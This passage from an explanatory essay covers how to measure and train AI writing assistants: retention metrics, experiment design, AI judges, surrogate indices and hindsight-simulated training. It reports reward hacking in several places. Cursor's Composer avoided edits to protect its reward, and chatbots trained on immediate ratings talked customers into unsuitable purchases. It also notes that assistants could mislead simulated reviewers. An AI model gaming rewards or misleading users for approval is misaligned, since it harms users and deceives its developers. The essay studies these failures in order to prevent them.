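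Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward Composer would have kept asking more of them and editing less. Cursor, which was monitoring how often the model made edits, noticed the decline and changed the reward.

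Measuring retention can encourage the same kind of avoidance, because it covers only text that users accept. A writing assistant that corrected only spelling would have nearly perfect retention. But a company shouldn't simply penalise questions, because somebody has to ask the charity for its missing reading scores, and the panels that asked people about their readers before drafting led to better papers.

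Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking harder to get away with, since real users want to get things done and won't tolerate tricks. They treat each attempted hack as a bug report. Their argument is reasonable for failures that users or engineers can see, such as an assistant that stops writing code, but less reassuring about mistakes that everyone overlooks.

They also say that Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as models work alone for longer, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. For a grant proposal, the complete result would include the funder's decision.

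### Why code is easier to check than prose

Retention is probably a better guide to usefulness for code than for prose, because bad code tends to crash or give wrong answers, and the programmer who kept it goes back to fix it. GitHub can also test a model before any user sees it, by inserting its suggestions into real projects and checking whether the projects still build and pass their tests. In one of GitHub's examples, a suggestion contained "dataet" where the program needed "dataset", a mistake that a computer can detect immediately.

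A spelling checker would catch "dataet" in an essay but miss a wrong number of schools in a grant proposal, and no automatic test can establish that a paragraph will persuade the reviewers. Even for code, GitHub found that the suggestions that passed the tests weren't always the ones programmers preferred, so it also has a language model score suggestions for quality, relevance and helpfulness.

### Text that survives unread

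Text can survive in a document because it is good or because nobody has reread it. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding assistants, found that 59.4% of the code the assistants produced survived into the versions users saved to their projects. The share was higher when users left nearly all the coding to the assistant, perhaps because the assistant did better work in those sessions or because the users checked less of it.

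A false sentence that the writer never notices has a retention of 100%. Measuring retention after a month instead of an hour helps only if someone rereads the passage in the meantime.

Survival also depends on where the text is. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines of code in 215 open-source projects and found that people did not change lines written by AI agents any sooner than lines written by humans. A file's size and recent changes were better predictors of whether agent-written code would change than the code itself was. The same may well be true of prose. People tend to rewrite an introduction many times, so a good sentence there may be replaced sooner than a poor one in an appendix. A fairer measure would compare the assistant's text with text the writer typed unaided in the same part of the document.

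Even with a comparison of this kind, the answer can depend on how researchers calculate it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports 44 versions of the analysis. In 42 of them, the estimates suggested that code written by agents under human supervision lasted longer than human-written code, but the difference was statistically clear in only 24. The difference was also mostly due to one assistant, Copilot.

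### Useful text that writers delete

Some text is useful even though the writer will delete it. The placeholder in Edit B of the grant proposal worsens the edit's retention score, just as it worsens its edit cost. Once the writer fills in the figure, 81% of Edit B's characters remain, whereas Edit A could have a retention of 100%.

Zhou and Sterman (2024), in *Ai.llude*, studied this kind of provisional text with 27 creative writers, most of them students or recent graduates. Each spent about an hour on a short story and could ask GPT-3.5 for a fluent continuation or for a deliberately unfinished text made of four unrelated fragments: a plot turn, a setting detail, a minor background event and a whimsical continuation.

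On average, the writers kept 60% of the words in a fluent suggestion and 16% of those in an unfinished one. They also rewrote the unfinished suggestions more, making an average of 795 insertions and deletions, compared with 444 for the fluent ones.

A writer who likes one fragment out of four will keep only about a quarter of the words, even before rewriting any, so a company that looked only at retention would drop the unfinished suggestions. But several writers said the fragments helped them compare directions for the plot. One never used any of the unfinished text in the story but said "it did help me think about what I wanted". Others preferred the fluent continuations, which needed less work and helped when they were stuck. Nobody judged the finished stories, so it isn't clear which kind of suggestion led to better ones.

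The number of edits is also ambiguous. One writer inserted a long passage about the narrator's past into the middle of a fluent suggestion and kept most of the surrounding text. The added passage looks like a repair in an edit count, though the writer was mostly adding to the story.

GitHub first trained its model for predicting the next edit on finished code changes, which don't include intermediate steps or abandoned attempts. The model tended not to edit unfinished code, often suggested nothing and did worse than an ordinary language model. GitHub then recorded volunteers' editing sessions and trained on those, with much better results. A company that compares an assistant's suggestions only with the final document also misses the intermediate steps.

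### Borrowed ideas and late acceptances

Edit logs can miss a suggestion's influence, because a writer can reject it and then make the same point in different words. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 people write an email without AI, and a proposal and a cover letter with it. From the logs, they estimated that accepted suggestions made up about 28–30% of the final drafts of the proposal and cover letter. They point out that this measure misses ideas that people paraphrase or retype, and can undercount accepted text that people rewrite heavily. The omission could be large, since the writers in Bhat and colleagues' study typed a lot themselves about topics they had seen suggested.

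Half of the participants, chosen at random, received the assistant's suggestions adapted to a sample of their own writing. They used about 5 percentage points more AI text than the others and felt more strongly that the writing was theirs, but the two groups' quality scores differed by only 0.01 on a seven-point scale. A company that measured only how much text people kept would have concluded that the adapted suggestions improved the writing.

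Shared documents add another difficulty, because people may accept a suggestion long after it appears. In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek, 2026), 14 teams spent a week using a shared editor where they could ask AI agents for help and get replies in the comments. People accepted suggestions they had requested themselves after 1.9 minutes on average. When a teammate had made the request, the average was 59.6 minutes, and the longest delay was almost 23 hours. A few very long delays probably account for much of that average, but a company that counted every suggestion as rejected after ten minutes would record those acceptances as rejections.

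Teams accepted 136 requested suggestions, and in 48 cases the person who accepted the suggestion had not requested it. If a third person later deletes the text, it is easy to mistake this disagreement between colleagues for one writer's change of mind. Teams accepted only 16 of the suggestions that agents made without a request in the comments. Some users felt overwhelmed by the number of comments and ignored some of them, so the fact that a suggestion was ignored is little evidence of its quality.

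### Combinations that reduce the errors

A company can avoid some of these mistakes by looking at several measures together. If it tracks the acceptance rate, the number of suggestions shown and the amount of text retained, it can see when acceptance has risen only because the assistant offers less text or splits it into smaller suggestions. It could also track document length to catch padding. Gooding and colleagues' annotators tended to give lower ratings when models inserted more text, so growing documents would be a reason to look more closely.

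What the writer does after accepting or deleting a suggestion also helps to explain the choice.

| What the log shows | Likely explanation | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The writer keeps the text and revises the sentences around it | The writer has reread the text and still wants it | The writer may not know enough to see an error |
| The writer keeps the text and never returns to the passage | The text was good enough, or nobody checked it | Which of these is true |
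| The writer deletes the text and then writes something with a similar meaning | The suggestion supplied a useful idea | The writer may have had the idea already |
| The writer deletes the text and complains or asks again | The suggestion failed | The writer's plans may have changed |

A company has to compare meanings as well as words to recognise a borrowed idea. Zhou and Sterman measured the share of a suggestion's words that remained, how close the rewritten version was in meaning, and the number of edits. If few words remain but the meaning is close, the writer has probably paraphrased the suggestion. They compared only the stretch of text where some of the suggestion survived, so a company would also have to search the rest of the document to find an idea that the writer retyped elsewhere.

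Similarity between a suggestion and the final text doesn't show where an idea came from, since a good suggestion often resembles what the writer was about to say. A company could test for influence by withholding some suggestions at random. If writers make a point more often after seeing it suggested than when the suggestion is withheld, the suggestion influenced them, even if they typed every word themselves. However, some users would go without help they might have wanted.

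It also makes sense to measure retention at several times, such as after a minute, after a day and when the document is finished. Text deleted within a minute was probably accepted by mistake, but if it lasted a week, it may have served its purpose in an earlier draft. In a shared document, the company should measure retention from the moment someone accepts the suggestion, and record who accepted it and who deleted it.

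A developer who combines all these measures into one score and trains on it may create new opportunities for reward hacking. It is safer to keep some of them out of training and use them as warning signs, as Cursor did with Composer's rate of editing.

None of these measures can detect an error that neither the writer nor any colleague notices. To estimate how often such errors remain, a company could have people check a random sample of retained claims against their sources, or ask readers to rate finished documents without telling them which assistant helped.

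## Measuring usefulness from finished documents and later work

To find out whether writers approve of edits that don't help them, researchers have to measure both approval and later results for the same writers. Those results can take months to arrive, as with a grant decision, but even Kewenig and colleagues, who did follow up with their writers, waited only three days.

### A study that could detect the gap

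Suppose a company is choosing between two assistants for people who write grant proposals. Assistant P writes polished, confident sentences, and users accept a lot of them. Assistant Q keeps limitations in the text and asks questions about missing figures, and users accept less of what it offers. The company could compare them as follows:

1. Before writing, each participant notes what the proposal is for, who will read it and what would count as success. The researchers preregister which result they will treat as the main one.
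2. A computer assigns each participant to P or Q at random.
3. The software logs what participants accept and reject. They rate the assistant as soon as they finish, before they hear what anyone else thinks.
4. Raters who don't know which assistant helped score the finished proposals against the goals from step 1.
5. Intended readers, in this case people who review grant applications, decide which proposals to fund and answer questions about what they read.
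6. Some months later, participants look at the edits again and rate them in hindsight.
7. In the same session, they write a short proposal with no assistant.

If writers approve more of P but Q does better with readers or in the later task, the results show a gap between short-term approval and long-term usefulness. If P does better on every measure, the company can keep relying on its acceptance data.

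Fixing the goal beforehand matters because people can easily adjust a goal to fit the finished document. It also gives raters a standard other than their own taste.

A small pilot can show whether the planned measures will work. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, the researchers planned to analyse how much writers changed the AI's paragraphs. Changes were so rare and small that the researchers analysed only whether each writer had made any.

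Raters also need to be blind to where the text came from. *LLM or Human?* (2026) asked people to choose among research abstracts written by a person, edited by an AI or written by an AI. Overall, 45% preferred the AI-edited abstracts, compared with 55% of those who knew each abstract's origin.

Step 5 tests what readers learned as well as what they liked. A reviewer may enjoy a proposal that claims "clear gains in reading" and wrongly conclude that the pilot was large. Asking the reviewer how many schools took part would reveal this mistake, which a rating would not show.

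For the hindsight rating, the software can show the old and new versions of a passage side by side without marking which one the writer chose. A charity that has just won a grant will probably rate every sentence in its proposal highly, so it makes sense to ask for the rating once before the decision and once after.

*CoWriter* (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026) describes a small study that included several of these steps. Fourteen graduate students each wrote two blog posts based on research papers, in sessions of up to 75 minutes. For one post, the assistant led them through planning, drafting and review, and kept asking for their views. For the other, they used the same underlying model without instructions to guide them in this way. Eleven students preferred the guided assistant for future use, and one preferred the ordinary one. Five outside readers also tended to prefer the guided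 posts, which they found more fluent and interesting. The students' approval therefore matched the readers' judgments of quality, perhaps because most of the students found the guided assistant less mentally demanding. The study did not include a later unassisted task, so we can't tell whether the students learned anything from the guidance.

### Why randomising single suggestions fails

A company has far more suggestions than writers to study, so it may have P make some of the suggestions in each document and Q make the rest. This works well enough for finding out which suggestions people accept, but it is a poor way to measure how the suggestions affect the document, because reviewers give the whole proposal one score that reflects the suggestions from both P and Q.

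Comparing many such documents doesn't solve the problem, because one edit can change the value of the next. Suppose P introduces the abbreviation "RP" for "reading partner" in the opening and uses it from then on, while Q writes the term out every time. These scores are invented:

| Opening | Later section | Reviewers' score |
|---|---|---|
| P defines "RP" | P uses "RP" | 6.5 |
| P defines "RP" | Q writes the term out | 6.2 |
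| Q writes the term out | Q writes the term out | 6.2 |
| Q writes the term out | P uses "RP" | 5.0 |

If the software picks an assistant separately for each section, all four combinations are equally common. Proposals with P's later section then average 5.75, and those with Q's average 6.2. The company would conclude that P's later suggestions make proposals worse, even though proposals written entirely with P score highest. The lower average comes from undefined abbreviations, which no one using only P would see.

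In this example, the separate estimates add up to the true difference between the two assistants. P's opening gains 0.75 points on average and its later section loses 0.45, which leaves 0.3. But the estimates are not guaranteed to add up when three or more edits jointly affect one another's value, and a real proposal may contain dozens of edits.

Researchers can instead randomise whole documents or whole writers. If each writer uses one assistant for one document and the other for the next, as in Amar and colleagues' study, differences in talent largely cancel out. However, writers may carry habits from one assistant over to the other, and researchers can't tell which one affected their later unaided work. To study learning, researchers have to give each writer only one assistant. If colleagues share documents, the whole team should get the same assistant.

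### How many writers the study needs

Let d be the standardised difference between the two groups (nearly the same as Hedges' g), and n the number of writers in each group. The measured difference varies by chance, with a standard error of √(2/n).

At the usual 5% significance level, researchers count a difference as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of getting such a result, which statisticians call 80% power, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors away. Therefore:

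d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

| Size of effect (d) | Writers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 63 |
| 0.3 | about 174 |
| 0.2 | about 390 |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 |

Detecting an effect half the size takes four times as many writers. An effect of 0.2 is small, but a company would want to know about it across millions of documents. Kewenig and colleagues found an effect of about this size for the second papers. With about 150 people per group, though, they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.33 or more, which helps explain why the result was so uncertain.

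Logging more suggestions from each writer does little to reduce the number of writers needed, because each writer still has only one finished proposal. Having every writer use both assistants helps much more. If the scores of a writer's two documents correlate at 0.5, the study needs about 196 writers in total, instead of 785 split into two groups. By the same formula, Amar and colleagues could reliably detect only effects of about 0.75 or more with their 14 writers.

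Inconsistent raters further increase the number of writers a study needs. If half of the variation in scores comes from the raters and half from the documents, a true effect of 0.2 looks like 0.14, and each group needs about 785 writers instead of 390. Averaging several raters' scores reduces this problem but adds to the cost.

### Dropout and cost

Each group needs 390 writers who finish the study. If 30% leave before the final task, the researchers must start with about 560 per group. If half leave, roughly the share that didn't answer Kewenig and colleagues' follow-up, they must start with 780.

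Recruiting more people doesn't help if different sorts of people leave the two groups. Suppose half the writers in each group would score 7 in the unaided task and half would score 5, whichever assistant they had used, so both groups should average 6. If Q's questions annoy the weaker writers and half of them quit, the remaining Q writers average about 6.33. Q then appears to have taught people something, but the average rose only because some weaker writers left. Researchers can pay people more for finishing and check whether the result would hold if everyone who left had done badly.

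Judging is expensive too. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, paid professional writers $100 to rank ten sets of three paragraphs. If a proposal takes as long to judge as one such set, three experts for each of 780 proposals would cost about $23,000. Paying the people who write the proposals would probably cost more, since two 75-minute sessions per person would total 1,950 hours. A large company could easily afford this, but Amar and colleagues point out that university researchers often can't.

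Time may be the greater obstacle for a company. A six-month follow-up would measure an assistant's usefulness well, but the company would probably have replaced that assistant by the time the follow-up ended.

### Who should judge the result

Looking back, the writer knows better than anyone what the document was supposed to do, but can't see where readers got confused and may still not know enough to spot a false claim.

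A document's intended readers are the best judges of whether it works on them. If a charity is seeking funding, a reviewer's decision to fund it is the outcome the charity wants. But readers are poor judges of what a document leaves out, and they can't tell whether it says what the writer meant.

Expert editors notice padding and weak structure that hinder other readers without their realizing it, but they may also apply tastes that the audience doesn't share. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared trained writers with AI models at imitating acclaimed authors. Lay readers preferred the AI's prose. Expert readers strongly preferred the human prose when the AI worked only from instructions and examples, but preferred the AI's after it had extra training on the authors' books. A popular novel is meant for lay readers, so a panel of experts might have picked the wrong version.

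Paid online raters are a poor substitute for either group. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), crowd workers rating summaries agreed with experts much less than two AI judges did on coherence, consistency and relevance. The crowd workers' most common score was 4 on every criterion, which suggests they weren't distinguishing the criteria very carefully. On fluency, both the crowd workers and the AI judges agreed with the experts less than expected by chance.

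### A model trained on expert edits

Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to train reward models to judge writing as experts do. They used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that expert writers had edited, each with a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The models were trained to predict the scores, to pick the edited version over the original, or both. This is similar to training on users' revisions, except that these editors' only task was to improve the prose.

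To test the models, the researchers combined five collections into a benchmark of 4,729 comparisons. In each comparison, a model picks the better written of two texts. The table shows how often three models chose correctly. The first is the best reward model, and the other two are general models from OpenAI.

| Collection | What it compares | Number | Trained on expert edits | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
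| Synthetic Mirror | Acclaimed authors and AI imitations | 1,120 | 99.8% | 67.7% | 7.5% |
| Art or Artifice | *New Yorker* stories and AI stories | 144 | 80.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% |
| LAMP | AI paragraphs before and after editing | 1,206 | 72.6% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
| Style Mimic | Award-winning authors and students imitating them | 300 | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
| LM Arena | AI texts that ordinary users compared | 1,959 | 51.0% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
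| Average of the five | | | 74.3% | 64.3% | 40.9% |

GPT-4o did worse overall than the 50% expected from guessing. It chose the AI imitation over the published author's text more than nine times in ten.

The average probably makes the reward model look better than it is. In Synthetic Mirror, the human-written text always counts as better, so a model can get a perfect score by recognising AI text, as a commercial AI detector did. Without this collection, the reward model averages 67.9% and o3 averages 63.5%, a much smaller gap.

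The LM Arena result is the most relevant to training on user choices. The model that had learned from expert edits predicted ordinary users' choices no better than chance. Those choices are noisy, and no model in the test predicted more than 60% of them. Still, we would expect this result if the qualities that experts improve differ from the ones that users choose by.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then asked nine professional writers to judge new text. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of the same models trained on the expert edits revised each draft 20 times. The writers ranked three texts at a time: the draft, the revision with the highest reward score, and a random revision that had scored no lower than the draft. The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, the random one 2.09 and the draft 2.26.

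Overall, the writers agreed with the reward model 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when two texts' scores differed by more than a point. An individual writer agreed with it only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point of each other, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. A study that uses such a model as a judge should therefore give little weight to a small difference between two documents, though small differences can still be informative when averaged over hundreds of documents.

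The researchers also retrained the model with paragraphs by award-winning authors, which they scored 10, and by published student writers, which they scored 7.5. AI models given only a brief instruction had median scores between 4.8 and 6.6, compared with 8.9 for award-winning authors. When the instruction supplied most of the content, the newest AI models rose to about 7.0, and students writing from the same content scored 8.6. Some of the award-winning authors' lead comes from the scores that the researchers assigned, and the AI models date from early 2025 or before. But the improvement suggests that the AI's prose was weak partly because it lacked content.

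These findings concern only the quality of short passages. The experts did not judge whether a text achieved its writer's goal, and nobody tested what readers learned from it. A model trained on these edits might also give a low score to a useful placeholder, as edit cost and retention do.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a later method that learns from finished expert writing. It looks for grading criteria that distinguish expert texts from an AI's current attempts, trains the AI to meet them, and repeats until the criteria no longer distinguish the two. This produced large gains in academic writing, stories and Wikipedia sections. However, the criteria may be biased towards the model that helped produce them, and they don't yet fully capture what makes the experts' writing good.

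### How well AI judges agree with experts

Off-the-shelf AI judges are cheap enough to use on every document in a study. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on long texts. On pairs of creative texts, the models agreed with experts 58% of the time on average, with a range of 51 to 64%. Giving the models detailed criteria raised their accuracy on one set of research reports from 55 to 71%, but made no real difference for creative writing.

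The order of the texts also affected some judges' verdicts. When the researchers swapped the order of two creative texts, GPT-5.2 gave conflicting verdicts on 46% of the pairs and Kimi-K2.6 on 11%. A study should therefore show an AI judge each pair in both orders.

Length and breadth can mislead a judge too. In one example, a very long report addressed the user's narrow chemistry question in only a few sentences. One AI judge gave the report 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

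AI judges agree more with experts when they have examples of what experts want. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 researchers to compare literature reviews in their own fields without knowing who or what had written them. Existing AI judges' rankings of the competing systems had a correlation of only about 0.47 with the experts' rankings, and the judges did especially badly on structure and on suggestions for research. An AI judge that could draw on the experts' earlier decisions reached about 0.78, which made it about as consistent with the experts as the experts were with one another.

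That comparison matters because disagreement among experts limits how well any judge can match them. *The Alien Space of Science*, a 2026 study, had experts compare ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, and an AI judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. With only ten pairs, the true figure for the AI judge could plausibly be from 54% to 80%. If experts often disagree about creative writing too, an AI judge that matches them 58% of the time may be better than that figure suggests.

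The wording of the question can also matter. According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), AI models that had been through the usual later stages of training passed a basic competence check when asked which of two stories was better. They all failed when asked which was more creative, although they had passed before that training.

Researchers can check how far to trust an AI judge by having people score some of the same documents. In *iRULER* (2026), two English tutors scored 96 of the study's 192 essays. Both scored 24 of these, and each scored another 36 alone. The tutors' agreement on the shared essays is a fair standard for the AI.

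In the study of grant proposals, the researchers should make this check separately for P and Q. A judge that scores polished sentences higher could agree fairly well with experts overall and still rate every P proposal half a point too high, which is enough to reverse the result.

### Predicting late results from early ones

A company that can't wait for funders' decisions may be able to predict them. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one prediction of a late outcome. Their method needs older records that include both the early measures and the late outcome, and a new experiment that so far has only the early measures. The company would:

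1. use the older records to find a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early measures and the writer's background;
2. apply the formula to everyone in the new experiment, which gives each person a surrogate index;
3. compare the average index of the two groups.

In the simplest case, the formula gives each early measure a weight, and:

estimated late effect = sum of (weight of each measure × the assistant's effect on that measure)

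Suppose that in the older records, each extra point from an expert editor is associated with a 4-percentage-point higher chance of a grant, and each extra percentage point of retention after a week with a 0.3-percentage-point higher chance. In the new experiment, editors score P's proposals 0.5 points higher than Q's, and retention is 10 percentage points higher. The estimated effect of using P instead of Q on the chance of a grant is 4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 10 = 5 percentage points.

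This is right only if the choice of assistant affects the grant solely through the early measures, so that two writers with the same background, editor's score and retention have the same chance of funding whichever assistant they used. Suppose P also leaves out that the pilot covered only two schools. The editor doesn't know about the schools and the charity doesn't notice the omission, so neither measure changes. But the reviewers look up the pilot, lose trust in the charity and become 8 percentage points less likely to fund it. The true effect of P is then 5 − 8 = −3 points, and the company has picked the worse assistant.

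More early measures can help. If the company also asked some blind readers to check the proposal's claims, they might notice the missing schools. If the late outcome is how well the writer works without the assistant, at least one early measure should be a short task done without it, because even a perfect description of the finished proposal shows little about what the writer learned.

The older records can also be misleading. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that a hidden cause may affect both the early and the late results. Experienced applicants, for example, may please editors and also win grants because funders know them. The formula then gives the editor's score too much weight unless it accounts for experience.

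The link between early and late results may also change. Athey and colleagues give the example of online adverts. If past adverts were informative, the people who clicked were often interested in buying, so clicks predicted sales. Clickbait adverts attract clicks that don't lead to sales. Similarly, retention may have predicted grants when writers reread the text they kept, but it may stop predicting them if writers keep P's text because it looks too polished to need checking.

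Athey and colleagues tested their method, the surrogate index, on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one county, Riverside, and used three other places as their older records. Over nine years, the Riverside programme raised employment by 6.4 percentage points. Using only the first six quarters of data on jobs, earnings and welfare payments, the surrogate index estimated 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gave 11.7 points. With only one quarter of data, the index's estimate was far too low, at 1.1 points.

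That result is impressive, but early employment naturally predicts later employment and was part of the nine-year average. An editor's score predicts a funder's decision much less directly.

Online companies have more experience with this problem. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts largely agreed that an early benefit rarely turns into a later harm, and that a measure's early value often predicts its later value as well as more elaborate methods do. Their views support the practice of relying on short experiments at these companies.

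Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, found something similar in 200 experiments at Netflix. Predictions from 14 days of data led to the same conclusion as the 63-day results about 95% of the time. But of the changes that the 63-day results justified launching, the predictions identified only 79% by one count and 65% by another. Many changes probably make no clear difference, which makes high overall agreement easier to achieve.

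One of the exceptions the experts described to Sigerson and colleagues concerns content quality, which a writing assistant changes. For a random group of users, Facebook once weakened the parts of its ranking system that held back clickbait and similar material. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users.

The experts concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few can show whether early measures predict late results. Athey and colleagues would like researchers to build a library of early measures that have done so correctly. Researchers would first have to run enough long studies of writing assistants to start such a library for them.

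## Training on simulated or delayed outcomes

A company usually wants to train its next assistant long before it hears which grant proposals won funding. Several research groups have tried to avoid this wait by simulating outcomes. One model gives advice or writes a draft, another plays the person who uses it, and the first model's reward depends on the simulated outcome.

### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

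Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, let raters see what came of a piece of advice before they judged it, which makes their ratings hindsight feedback. (The initials stand for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation".) The foresight value of a conversation is how well the user expects things to go, given what they believe when it ends. The hindsight value is how well things should go according to a world model, which is a model that predicts consequences. In simplified form:

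foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) × U(s)

Here, s is a possible state of the world and U(s) is how good it would be for the user. The user thinks s has probability b(s), and the world model gives it probability w(s).

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture. A set is worth 1 to the customer if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. The world model has the product data and puts the chance at 20%, but the chatbot assures the customer that the set has 8K, and the customer is now 95% sure:

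foresight value = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90

hindsight value = 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × (−1) = −0.60

A better sales pitch might make the customer 99% sure, which would raise the foresight value to 0.98 but leave the hindsight value at −0.60. Buying nothing is worth 0, so a chatbot trained on hindsight scores higher by talking the customer out of the purchase. The world model's estimate for the television may be wrong, but the chatbot can't change it by making bolder claims, as long as the developers keep the conversation out of the world model's input.

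One round of the simulation goes like this:

1. A simulated customer with a fixed requirement asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see the price and eight features of each, but the customer has to ask about the features.
2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves.
3. The world model works out the consequence, such as whether the television has 8K.
4. The customer, who now knows this, says which of two shops' chatbots gave the better service.
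5. The developers train the chatbot on these comparisons in the usual way.

Training on immediate feedback is the same without step 3.

Liang and colleagues tested this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, with 10,000 training comparisons for each. A large model, Llama 3.1 70B, served as the customer, the judge and the world model, and two smaller Llama models were the chatbots. The researchers also calculated each customer's true utility, which was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that didn't meet the customer's requirement. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,860 when the cheapest suitable product cost $1,438 scored 0.77.

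In the shopping task, ratings rose and true utility fell as training on immediate feedback continued. One model trained this way ended with an average rating equivalent to about 4.9 out of 5 and a utility of −0.71, meaning that most of its customers bought something unsuitable. When trained on hindsight feedback, the same model ended with a rating of about 3.8 out of 5 and a utility of 0.18. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course tasks, and hindsight feedback again improved utility.

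Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use two of the shopping chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot right after deciding whether to buy a product, and again after buyers had learned whether it met their requirement. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, and the regret rate was how often they returned it.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
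|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company with only the first row of data could not have told the two chatbots apart. The differences in the other rows are far too large to be due to chance. However, the study covered only ten shopping scenarios, the answers were written in advance, and nobody spent their own money.

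The hindsight has to cover everything the user cares about. In one of the researchers' examples, a chatbot trained with hindsight told a customer that only a $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks, although a $770 one did too. A customer who later learns that the racks adjust, but not that the cheaper dishwasher also has them, has no reason to complain.

None of these tasks was document editing. A world model can look up a television's resolution without reading the chatbot's claims, but a simulated grant reviewer has to read the proposal, which contains the assistant's sentences, so the assistant could earn a high reward by misleading the reviewer. A developer could reduce this risk by giving the simulated reviewer separate information, such as the records of the charity's pilot. But a reviewer who knows more than real reviewers do would also penalise omissions that real ones never notice.

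In the invented grant proposal example, 70 of 100 writers chose Edit A ("clear gains in reading") over Edit B (two schools and a missing figure), so a reward model scored A higher by 0.85. Suppose that, before choosing, the writers see how simulated reviewers who know about the pilot rate the finished proposals, which get 5.8 with A and 6.4 with B. Some writers might still prefer A because it needs no further work, but say 60 of the 100 now choose B. The reward model then scores B higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If the simulated reviewers know only what is in the proposal, they may well prefer A, and seeing their ratings would make the writers more confident in their mistake.

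The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much it can miss by stopping after N steps:

largest missing value = γ^(N+1) × (best reward − worst reward) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and each step is worth between 0 and 1, the estimate can leave out up to 9 units of value with no hindsight and up to 2.5 with twelve steps of hindsight. These limits hold only if the consequences shown are correct. For a grant proposal, most of the value comes in one step near the end, so a simulation that stops when the charity submits its application leaves out nearly everything the charity wanted.

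### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Faltings, Galley and colleagues had already trained a model with a simulated user in *Interactive Text Generation* (2023). The simulated user had access to the target sentence and changed a few words at a time to steer the model towards it. The model came closer to the target when it received six of these changes over three rounds than when it received all six at once.

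Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, extended the idea to whole documents and ordinary conversation. Their method judges each reply by simulating what happens next. The score, which they call the multiturn-aware reward, is:

MR(m | h, g) = average of R(h + m + f | g)

Here m is the reply, h is the conversation so far, g is the user's goal and f is a simulated continuation. R scores the whole conversation. For documents:

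R = similarity of the final document to a goal document + interactivity − length penalty

Another model rates interactivity from 0 to 1, according to how well the assistant engages with the user. The length penalty is 0.0001 for each token (a word or part of a word) that the user reads or writes, up to 1. To limit computation, the researchers average over three continuations, each at most two turns long.

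A multiturn-aware reward can favor a question that looks unhelpful when the assistant asks it. In one programming example, a user asked for code that splits a text file into words. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred a reply with a complete program, even though the program relied on wrong guesses about what the user wanted. The multiturn-aware reward was much higher for a reply that asked questions first, because the user's answers led to a correct program.

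For the writing task, GPT-4o-mini played a user who had a published article in mind and wanted something like it. Wu and colleagues instructed it to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes. They measured how closely the final document matched the article with BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words. The original model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 32.2 out of 100. Telling it to ask questions raised the score to 35.0, and the two trained versions that learned during the simulated conversations scored 36.8 and 38.5. These two versions also gave the simulated user less to read, about 2,000 tokens per conversation instead of 2,490.

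BLEU is itself a fairly weak proxy for this purpose, because it gives a low score to a good article that makes the same points in other words and a high score to one that copies the original's false claims. The version that scored 36.8 also raised the original model's interactivity score from 46 to 92, but this is less impressive because interactivity was part of the reward.

Wu and colleagues then asked 201 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. People with the trained assistant were 17.6% more satisfied than those with the original model, and they finished 10.4% sooner. By contrast, Kewenig and colleagues' panels, which also asked writers about their goals, took longer and got lower ratings. The timing of the questions may explain some of the difference. Wu and colleagues' trained assistant asked questions as the need arose. Their third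 assistant, the original model with instructions to ask questions, often asked unnecessary ones and was slower than the other two.

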